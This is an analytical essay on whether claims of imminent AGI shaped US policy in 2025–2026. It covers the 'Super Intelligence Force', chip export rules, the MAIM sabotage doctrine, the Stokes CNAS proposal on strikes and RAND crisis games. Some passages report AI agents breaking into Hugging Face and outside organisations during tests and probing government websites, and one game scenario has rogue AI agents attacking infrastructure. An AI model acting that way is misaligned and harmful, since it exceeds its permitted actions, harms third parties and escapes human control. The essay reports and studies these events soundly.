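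### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vance and Hegseth are members, and the Force has 120 days to report to the president. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

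Since Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, the Force's tasks are more informative than its name. According to a charter described in the press, the Force will study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether the law should make AI laboratories tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. All of these would be worth studying even if AI stopped improving.

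The Force followed the White House Accord of 29 September, signed by Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In the one-page text, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing published at the launch gave the Force a role in enforcing them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have.

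Clayton speaks most urgently about rivals. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to a Reuters report relayed in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). After the Force's first meeting, he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical ability and that "we need to stay ahead of them", Frudd reported for *The Epoch Times*. Earlier that week, prosecutors had accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in the company's office. Clayton responded by calling victory in the race "a national security prerogative".

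This sounds like the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, but in these remarks Clayton did not say what the United States had to build first, or by when. By being first, he could have meant having the best models every year, with no end point. The actions he listed from the first meeting were also modest. They included a plan to carry out the Accord, a risk study by the president's science advisers and regular reports on jobs from the Department of Labor.

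### Chip sales as a harder test

Decisions about chips reveal more about officials' urgency than task forces do, because someone loses a lot from them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers.

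An administration that expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would have had strong reason to refuse chip sales to China. The approvals are therefore some of the best evidence that claims of imminent AGI had not persuaded the people in charge of export policy. This evidence is not conclusive, because some supporters of the sales argued that China would become dependent on American technology, and a person could believe that while expecting AGI soon. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

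US chip policy became stricter in November 2026. The Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, and six other companies. Members of Congress from both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the defence act for fiscal 2027, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. These measures would hurt Nvidia, so they meet the cost test for urgency.

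These bills don't show that claims of imminent AGI made officials feel more urgency, because lawmakers who had never heard of AGI could have voted for them. The push to pass them came after the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Several of the bills were older than the scandal, but it gave them momentum.

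### What else could have caused the urgency

AI companies' forecasts reached Washington alongside test results, accidents, Chinese advances and an election. Each could have produced much of the same activity.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, shows how a tested ability can affect an official. In March 2026 he wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that he asked about China's most influential AI figures, its security practices and what sabotage of frontier models might look like. In another letter in May, Banks (2026) treated Anthropic's Mythos model as an occasion to rethink national security policy on AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that Mythos could complete tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tests could reliably measure.

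*AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Banks asked the administration in June to prepare for AI that improves itself without human help. Forecasts of superintelligence rely heavily on self-improvement, and they may well have influenced him. But he made the request after a new model had impressed him, and Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that same week. Testers can measure what a model does, and officials may act on the results without accepting any forecast.

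The incidents of 2026 are an even stronger rival explanation. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) links the Force to such incidents, and the proposed duty to report breaches and hacking closely matches them. An official could want action because of these incidents without having any opinion on when AGI would arrive.

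The incidents and the forecasts are hard to fully separate because company leaders cited the incidents as evidence for the forecasts. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he warned about what AI swarms could do within a year. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that, because industries rarely warn that their own products could be catastrophic, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over". She wants Congress to set up a commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her argument shows how a company's alarm can become a reason to act, but she was writing because Congress and the president had not yet agreed on what to do.

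Chinese progress in AI worries officials for reasons that do not depend on AGI. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to Huawei telephone equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The committee's main concern in the report is that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models, and its first recommendation is an American alternative at a competitive price.

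Electoral politics mattered too. When Trump announced the Force a month before the November elections, anger about data centres was affecting congressional races. Democrats won both houses, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But electoral pressure does not explain everything, because the government kept acting after the vote. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that two days after the vote, the Justice Department announced its own "Super Intelligence" task force to protect the technology from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

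House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its chairs, Nathaniel Moran, had warned in June 2025 that AI would soon do its own research. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting an AI bill to require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her proposal had the clearest link to the AGI argument of any that followed the election, but it was still a draft.

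### How much a piece of evidence should change the estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that AGI claims drove a decision, meaning that officials would not have made it without them. The analyst then finds a memo in which the officials mention AGI. Such a memo would exist 80% of the time if the claims had driven the decision and 40% of the time if they had not, because officials also use fashionable words to justify what they already wanted. The estimate rises to

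(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52,

or about 46%. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claims mattered still leaves the analyst thinking that they probably didn't.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the estimate to 63%. If the second document had copied its wording from the first, the analyst should keep the estimate at 46%.

Now suppose the evidence is a new task force, and a recent series of AI break-ins would have led to one 72% of the time even without any AGI claims. The estimate then rises only from 30% to 32%. The task force may be more important than the memo, but it provides almost no evidence about which cause was at work.

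Evidence can also lower the estimate. Suppose the analyst has reached 46% and then learns that the same officials approved a large sale of advanced chips to the rival. If they were four times as likely to approve the sale without added urgency from AGI claims as with it, the estimate falls to about 18%.

### Influence, echoes and targets

The table applies the tests of cost and trace to the main decisions. The last column records what officials were most worried about.

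| Decision | Cost to those who made it | Link to an AGI claim | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project recommendation, November 2024 | Very low | Explicit | China |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | High | Plausible, given Buchanan's views | China and misuse |
| Steering committee, December 2025 | Low | Explicit in its duties, and its sponsor had heard testimony on AGI | Both |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Low | Weak, since the incidents explain it | The technology |
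| "Super Intelligence Force", October 2026 | Low | Mostly shared language | Both |
| Chip rule and blacklisting, November 2026 | High | None visible | China |

Talk of AGI shaped both the recommendation and the steering committee, but neither required much commitment. Clayton's remarks about being first mostly repeat the language of the claim, and the Force he leads is easier to explain by the incidents. The Diffusion Rule is the only major commitment in the table that a belief in short timelines may have shaped, and the next administration abandoned it within months.

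When officials expressed urgency about AI, they were usually worried about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Officials sometimes gave the same answer to warnings about the technology itself. Soon after Amodei called for a slowdown, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said this was a race the United States could not lose (*A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, Népszava, citing Politico). Vance had responded similarly when Douthat asked him about a pause.

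The work officials assigned was more evenly divided. The steering committee has to study both what adversaries might do with AGI and how people could override it. The Force's leaders talk about staying ahead of China, but many of its tasks are about accidents and attacks at home. The two reports due around the beginning of February 2027 could provide better evidence. If either includes a request for money or new powers because its writers expect AGI by a particular date, the forecasts will have influenced a decision with real consequences.

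## Judging whether preventive options are gaining ground

Officials can feel urgency about AI without wanting to attack anyone. To judge whether claims about AGI are making preventive action more likely, an analyst has to track each preventive option separately and assess how far it has moved from being proposed in essays towards being ordered by officials.

### The options and the signs to look for

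The mildest option is to deny a rival's AI industry chips, chip-making tools and other help. Covert sabotage goes further: hackers or agents could corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and leave the victim unsure whether anyone was to blame. An open cyberattack could shut down data centres or the power stations that supply them, and military strikes could destroy those facilities.

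An essay proposing a preventive option requires little of its author. An exercise takes up participants' time, and it is stronger evidence when serving officials organise it than when a think tank does. A plan names forces and targets, but armed forces plan for many wars that no leader wants. A policy commits the government by declaring a red line, granting legal authority or spending money.

| Option | Evidence that it had moved beyond essays | Public record, late 2026 |
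|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rules that give AGI as the reason for withholding technology | Controls in force, with other published reasons |
| Covert sabotage | New authority or money for operations against AI projects, or leaks about them | Proposals, and a senator's question to the Pentagon |
| Open cyberattack | A declared threshold for attacking, or military exercises built around one | Proposals |
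| Military strikes | Target lists, a declared red line, talks with allies about retaliation | Proposals, and a think tank's call for a scenario exercise |

The evidence has to concern advanced AI specifically, because American spies would take an interest in Chinese laboratories anyway. A lack of public reports is weaker evidence against sabotage than against strikes, because sabotage can go unnoticed. The Stuxnet worm had been attacking Iran's nuclear programme for some time before security researchers found it in 2010.

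Think tanks already run exercises on AGI crises, but these do not show that the government is planning anything. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND sessions in which players face such a crisis under a mock national security adviser.

### Export controls as denial

Denial is the only one of these options the United States openly uses against China's AI industry. Claims about AGI are part of the reason, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. After ChatGPT appeared, key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI, and it became a popular view in policy circles that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. People who believed all three concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting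 AGI first.

The timing limits how much claims of imminent AGI can explain, since the Commerce Department issued its first sweeping chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release. A few people in national security circles had been thinking about advanced AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. But the department's published reasons were that China could use the chips for weapons, military decision-making and repression, and those reasons would hold even if AGI were impossible.

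Belief in short timelines may well have made some officials keener on the later controls, as Buchanan's interview suggests, but the government did not publicly justify the controls that way. This affects how long they are likely to last. The case for a rule aimed at China's existing weapons programmes holds for as long as those programmes exist, whereas officials who had justified a rule by predicting AGI in 2027 would need another reason to keep it in 2028.

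Nor has denial gained ground steadily, since the Trump administration loosened chip controls before it tightened them in November 2026.

### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will go beyond denial. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

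One argument holds that if a state races to build superintelligence ahead of everyone else, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would endanger every country, while keeping control would leave rivals at that state's mercy. Rivals could covertly interfere with training runs or, at the extreme, strike data centres. By this reasoning, a state that expects such a response should not make the attempt.

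The argument depends on how decisive superintelligence would be. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overpower others with cyberweapons or drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that fear. A nuclear power's survival is clearly at stake only if its rival gains a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide one by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence reliable, but Fearon doubts these possibilities.

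MAIM also requires AI to advance fast enough to frighten rivals, yet slowly and visibly enough for them to intervene. If superintelligence emerged within days, they would find out too late. If it took decades, they could catch up or adapt, and no single moment would force them to choose. Sabotage also has to be easy, and the victim has to accept the loss instead of escalating.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a fact and partly as a plan. In their abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In their executive summary the world is "already approaching" it, and in their introduction it "could emerge". They also advise governments on how to maintain it. States should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see something of what happens inside them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in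 ASI Deterrence*, treats the argument mainly as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from reaching artificial superintelligence. (Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or IAPS.)

Events so far give the forecast little support. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies had already started several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. Those companies have since made a great deal of progress, and there is no public evidence that a government has sabotaged any of them. A defender of MAIM could answer that rivals don't yet consider the projects close enough to success, or that the sabotage was secret. Either answer might be right, but a forecast that can always be defended this way gives officials little warning of when an attack would come.

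### Objections and replies

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in 2025 that MAIM's threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The number of targets would depend on how concentrated the industry is. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, considers a future in which much of the economy depends on a few dozen enormous campuses. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each site and needs to disable them all. The attack would succeed 73% of the time with three sites, 12% with 20, and almost never with 200. An attacker who only wanted to delay the rival by some months could disable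 fewer sites, and might not need missiles if hackers could spoil the training run.

Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre, gives another reason to doubt that prevention would work. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. He also describes a scenario in which thousands of autonomous drones attack government leaders overnight. This scenario may leave listeners feeling that something must be done before a rival gets AGI, but his point about the facilities suggests that prevention would be very hard.

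Mazarr and his colleagues also doubt that spies could report on a rival's progress reliably enough to justify starting a war, especially since there is no obvious threshold between safe and dangerous progress. Each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They add that the threat of a strike might not deter anyone, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike, which would reward states for moving quickly and in secret.

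Hendrycks and colleagues had partly conceded the problem of thresholds. They list defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended problems where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Their proposals for communication and transparency are meant to reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, and their emphasis on covert operations partly answers the complaint about hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a separate response to critics. But transparency that reveals the location of a government's most important computers also helps a rival target them.

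People also disagree about what kept the peace in the Cold War. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. The comparison is less clear-cut than he suggests. The superpowers protected their missiles so that they could always retaliate, but in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences they agreed to leave most of their cities exposed. A data centre is a source of power, like a missile, but also something its owner cannot bear to lose, like a city, so people can use the Cold War to argue either for protecting data centres or for leaving them vulnerable.

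Critics also say that MAIM could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If American officials read that China is bound to sabotage their laboratories, they may hide those laboratories and prepare to sabotage China's. Chinese officials would see the preparations and respond in kind, and both governments would then be behaving as the theory predicts, partly because they had read it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue instead that the pursuit of a decisive breakthrough tempts rivals to act before it is too late, and they cite American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger would vanish if nobody wrote about it, but a less convincing defence of announcing escalation ladders now, since Mazarr finds that neither side yet seems to be thinking in these terms.

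### What Stokes proposed in *Superpowers and AGI*

Talk of striking data centres has moved closer to government since 2023, when the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He wanted to enforce a worldwide halt to dangerous AI, not help one country win a race. By December 2025, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with many former officials on its staff, listed military preemption among the policies people were proposing for AGI. CNAS (2025) recommended humility instead, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

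On 27 August 2026 the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had been a national security adviser to Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how that would affect relations between the United States and China, without predicting when or whether AGI will arrive. He rejects the strongest version of the claim that AGI would be decisive, because a state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail.

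Stokes makes nine recommendations. One is that the government run an exercise on when and how it would intervene against a Chinese AGI project, though the executive summary does not mention bombing. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, find better ways to track progress towards it, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the "final option" and says they carry the greatest risk of escalation. His options include preventive strikes, launched before China has AGI, in case a surprise breakthrough brings China close to it. Officials would have to decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh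 the risk of a general war.

Stokes's own analysis makes that last option hard to justify. If AGI does not automatically lead to dominance, the United States would be risking nuclear war to prevent something it might be able to live with. Players in an exercise might recognize this and decide that no intervention was worth the danger. But the exercise could also accustom officials to the idea of intervening, which is a reason to include players who are free to reject every option.

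At an online launch event on 3 September, Stokes went somewhat further than his written recommendation, saying that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Such an assessment is still preparation, but it is closer to planning than an exercise is, because agencies that know what intelligence they need start to collect it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

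### How the press reported it

Stokes's discussion of strikes assumes that AGI is imminent or real and that China is about to get it first. Much of the coverage dropped or changed at least one of these conditions. Several headlines also presented strikes as something he wanted officials to carry out, rather than an option for them to examine.

The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider", and the article's summary mentioned preparing drills, but neither said that Stokes was only assuming AGI was near. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) ("Crazy proposal"), from the German site WinFuture, left out more. Its headline said that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres, and its summary replaced AGI with superintelligent AI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026),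 an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reduced the report to a suggestion of military strikes.

TechRadar explained that Stokes was discussing a scenario in which China got ahead, but it also said his report "suggests that AGI is inevitable". It called him a US national security officer, which makes a think-tank researcher sound like a serving official. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg came closest to reporting the stipulation, since it explained that Stokes took the arrival of AGI as his starting point. But it too described that arrival as inevitable, which turns an assumption made for analysis into a belief about the future.

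Later accounts also changed the meaning of some of Stokes's words. At the launch, after urging agencies to work out what intelligence they would need, Stokes said that it was important to think through "the particulars of that". Wilkins put this remark directly after a sentence from the report about bombing, so Stokes appeared to mean the particulars of bombing. In the same remark, Stokes said that policymakers in the nuclear age had learned the science and worked backwards from it to policy. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times took this for an admission that he had set out to influence policy. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* makes the better point that CNAS's proposals could reach officials more easily than most, because Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, helped to found the think tank. That is a reason to watch the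 proposals, but it does not show that any official has accepted them.

Several of these articles relied on the same news story about the launch. An analyst who counted headlines would conclude that there were many calls for strikes, when there was only one report and most of the articles criticized it.

### Preparing for AGI without attacking

Some analysts take the dangers of AGI seriously but reject preventive attack. In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller argue that the danger comes largely from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make American AI more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. These countermeasures would matter most if China reached AGI first, which neither export controls nor sabotage can rule out. The strategy is not meant to slow AI down, so it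 does much less for someone whose main fear is that an AI will escape control.

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Washington would improve its intelligence on AI progress worldwide, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect all of society against AI-driven attacks and accidents. It would also disperse, conceal and defend its data centres.

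Mazarr's assessment depends on his view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects a thousand small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and held up in others by laboratory tests or factory production. No single step would then give a country control over its rivals. He thought the nearer danger was a series of separate incidents, some perhaps months away. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that expectation, since one American company's agents attacked another American company. Amodei's claim that AI is now speeding up AI research counts against his expectation of small steps. Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold would change his assessment, and that leaders might act on the mere belief that one exists.

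Mazarr's promise of restraint leaves the commitment problem unsolved. A state that is behind fears what the leading state will do with AGI, and a pledge not to bomb data centres does not address that fear. Restraint in using new capabilities would help more, but the leading state could abandon it later. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, which is why he relies mainly on resilience.

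Resilience can also alarm a rival. If the United States protected its data centres so well that nobody could sabotage them, China would lose its last means of stopping an American project it feared. By the logic of MAIM, China would therefore have reason to act before the protection was complete. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr's argument is stronger if AGI brings gradual advantages, because China could then wait and adapt.

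### Whether any government has endorsed preventive force

No published American law, strategy or directive is known to endorse using force to stop another country from building AGI. The duties Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee include defending against an adversary's AGI, but not preventing an adversary from building it. Senator Banks came closer to raising prevention when he asked Hegseth what sabotage of frontier models might look like, but he may have been asking only about how to protect American models.

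No public evidence shows that the Situation Room exercises Sullivan began in 2022 included sabotage or strikes, but a classified contingency plan could exist without anyone outside government knowing.

States now attack data centres in war. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran's enemy was using that infrastructure at the time, and the host countries could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither would be true of an attack on a Chinese laboratory over a system that did not yet exist. The public policy of the United States and China has been to talk. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions of AI.

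## What people choose in simulated AGI crises

As far as the public record shows, no president has had to decide whether to stop a Chinese AGI project by force, but players in an exercise can face that decision. Organisers control what players hear about AGI and observe what they choose. They can also run the same crisis twice and change only one thing, such as how soon the rival expects to succeed. Researchers can't isolate the effect of claims about AGI this way by studying hearings or budgets, because real officials heard those claims alongside everything else that was happening.

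RAND has used games to study an unfamiliar technology before. In the 1950s, its researchers built the first political-military simulations to study how nuclear weapons would affect war and international politics, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early Cold War work.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

When RAND published its first report on the "Day After AGI" exercises in October 2025, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours (each session's length multiplied by its number of players). RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the exercises, now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

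A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss what the crisis means and what to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

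RAND designed the exercises to find out what the government should prepare. Notetakers record what players argue over and which capabilities and plans they wish they had. The reports are therefore much better evidence of why players disagreed than of how many wanted to use force.

### "Two Moonshots"

The scenario closest to a real claim of imminent AGI is "Two Moonshots". RAND ran it six times with 10 to 16 players a session, which would make 60 to 96 seats in total. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

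Neither report proves that AGI is near. China might miss its target, and the company has an interest in being believed. Predd and colleagues found that players recognised this and discussed how to judge the technical claims behind both reports. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

Players still had to recommend something, and they often called for capital investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The first two recommendations resemble requests AI companies made to the White House in March 2025.

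Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. How seriously players considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on how large they thought the first-mover advantage would be. Those who believed it would be large wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

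Countering China's progress could mean anything from export controls to sabotage. The report's key takeaways don't specify which measures players had in mind or how many favoured force. The takeaways are good evidence that experienced people will discuss destabilising options in such a crisis, but they provide no evidence that most would choose them.

The exercise also shows how a definition can create urgency. What each player meant by AGI affected how much time they thought they had, and therefore what they recommended.

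The pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to be decisive. But it doesn't show that the belief caused the recommendation. Someone who has long distrusted Beijing may be more likely both to believe that AGI would be decisive and to favour an aggressive response, even in a crisis that had nothing to do with AGI.

### Uncertainty about an attacker

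In "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

Players wanted different things depending on whom they blamed for the crisis. If China had caused it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they saw that they could hardly do both. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening defences for military command systems.

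Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that uncertainty about further attacks inclined players towards more aggressive responses and "a greater focus on preventive action". Prevention here meant stopping the next cyberattack, even if that caused serious disruption at home, rather than stopping a rival from building AGI, so it would be a mistake to quote the phrase as support for attacks on Chinese laboratories. The finding does suggest that uncertainty about a threat doesn't necessarily make officials cautious.

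*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a larger study of cyberattacks rather than AGI, suggests the opposite. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team could use a cyberattack against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that were overconfident about their cyberattack's effects posed a greater danger because they planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

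Schneider and colleagues changed what players knew and compared their choices. This gives stronger evidence of cause than RAND's players' statements about what further attacks would make them want. If the result also applies to AGI, officials who feel certain that AGI will be decisive, or that an attack would work, may be more worrying than those who don't know what to believe.

### "Breakwater" and other games

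RAND's "Breakwater" deals directly with preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, April 2026) describes a game about when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks, military force or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft to slow each other down. One of its research questions is how beliefs about AI development timelines affect players' behaviour and risk tolerance.

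It would be premature to cite "Breakwater" as evidence of what people choose in AGI crises, because RAND presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Researchers can use these hypotheses to decide what to test next, in particular whether players who expect AGI sooner accept more danger to stop it, but they can't use a few games to estimate the size of any such effect.

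Other games let players act over a longer period. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) introduces one about how countries develop and adopt AGI and how this affects relations between them. In *Intelligence Rising*, a board game, four teams usually play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours and that its creators, who also built an online version, learn more from in-person games. Across 43 games, facilitators often saw teams use cyber operations, especially for espionage. Spying on a rival's laboratory is a much milder act than destroying it, but a spy with access to its network may be able to do both.

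### Why these choices may not predict real ones

A scenario that announces the arrival of AGI removes the doubt that real officials have. They don't know whether AGI is two years away or thirty, and many suspect that the people warning them are selling something. "Two Moonshots" has less of this problem than most, because it leaves players to judge the claims. But even there, the president's senior advisers are already meeting about AGI, whereas a real warning might get no further than a deputy. The exercise that CNAS called for in August 2026 would have the same weakness if it began by assuming that AGI was imminent.

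In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's Mitre and Predd say that they consider timelines uncertain but accept AGI as technically credible, because assuming the opposite could leave the country unprepared. This premise is sensible for contingency planning, but it means we can learn little from RAND's exercises about officials who reject it.

Such officials are probably rare among the players. To recruit players for "Robot Insurgency", RAND began with current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom invitees or its own experts recommended. An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy is less likely to be invited, and less likely to spend two hours playing if invited.

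The sessions also differed greatly in who was present.

| "Robot Insurgency" session | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government in these roles, and 11 of the 17 were in the last session. If the players in that session had behaved differently from the others, there would be no way to tell whether the cause was their experience, the facilitator or one persuasive player. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions.

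The "Robot Insurgency" report lists gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have also funded work on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise, but a sceptical official might reasonably ask who chose the scenarios.

A simulated strike kills nobody, and no voter or general will hold it against the player who recommended it. This could make players bolder than they would be in office. But players also sit among colleagues while a notetaker writes down what they say, which could make them more careful. Analysts cannot correct for these effects without knowing which is larger.

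These complaints are familiar to people who run war games. An article on the defence site War on the Rocks says that most games described as analytic have too few runs, too many uncontrolled variables and too few baselines for comparison. It also argues that they are still worth playing, because a game followed by a debrief can reveal the reasoning and social pressure behind an answer that a survey would only record. "Two Moonshots" is useful for this reason, since its players' arguments show which beliefs an experiment ought to vary.

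### An experiment that would test the claims

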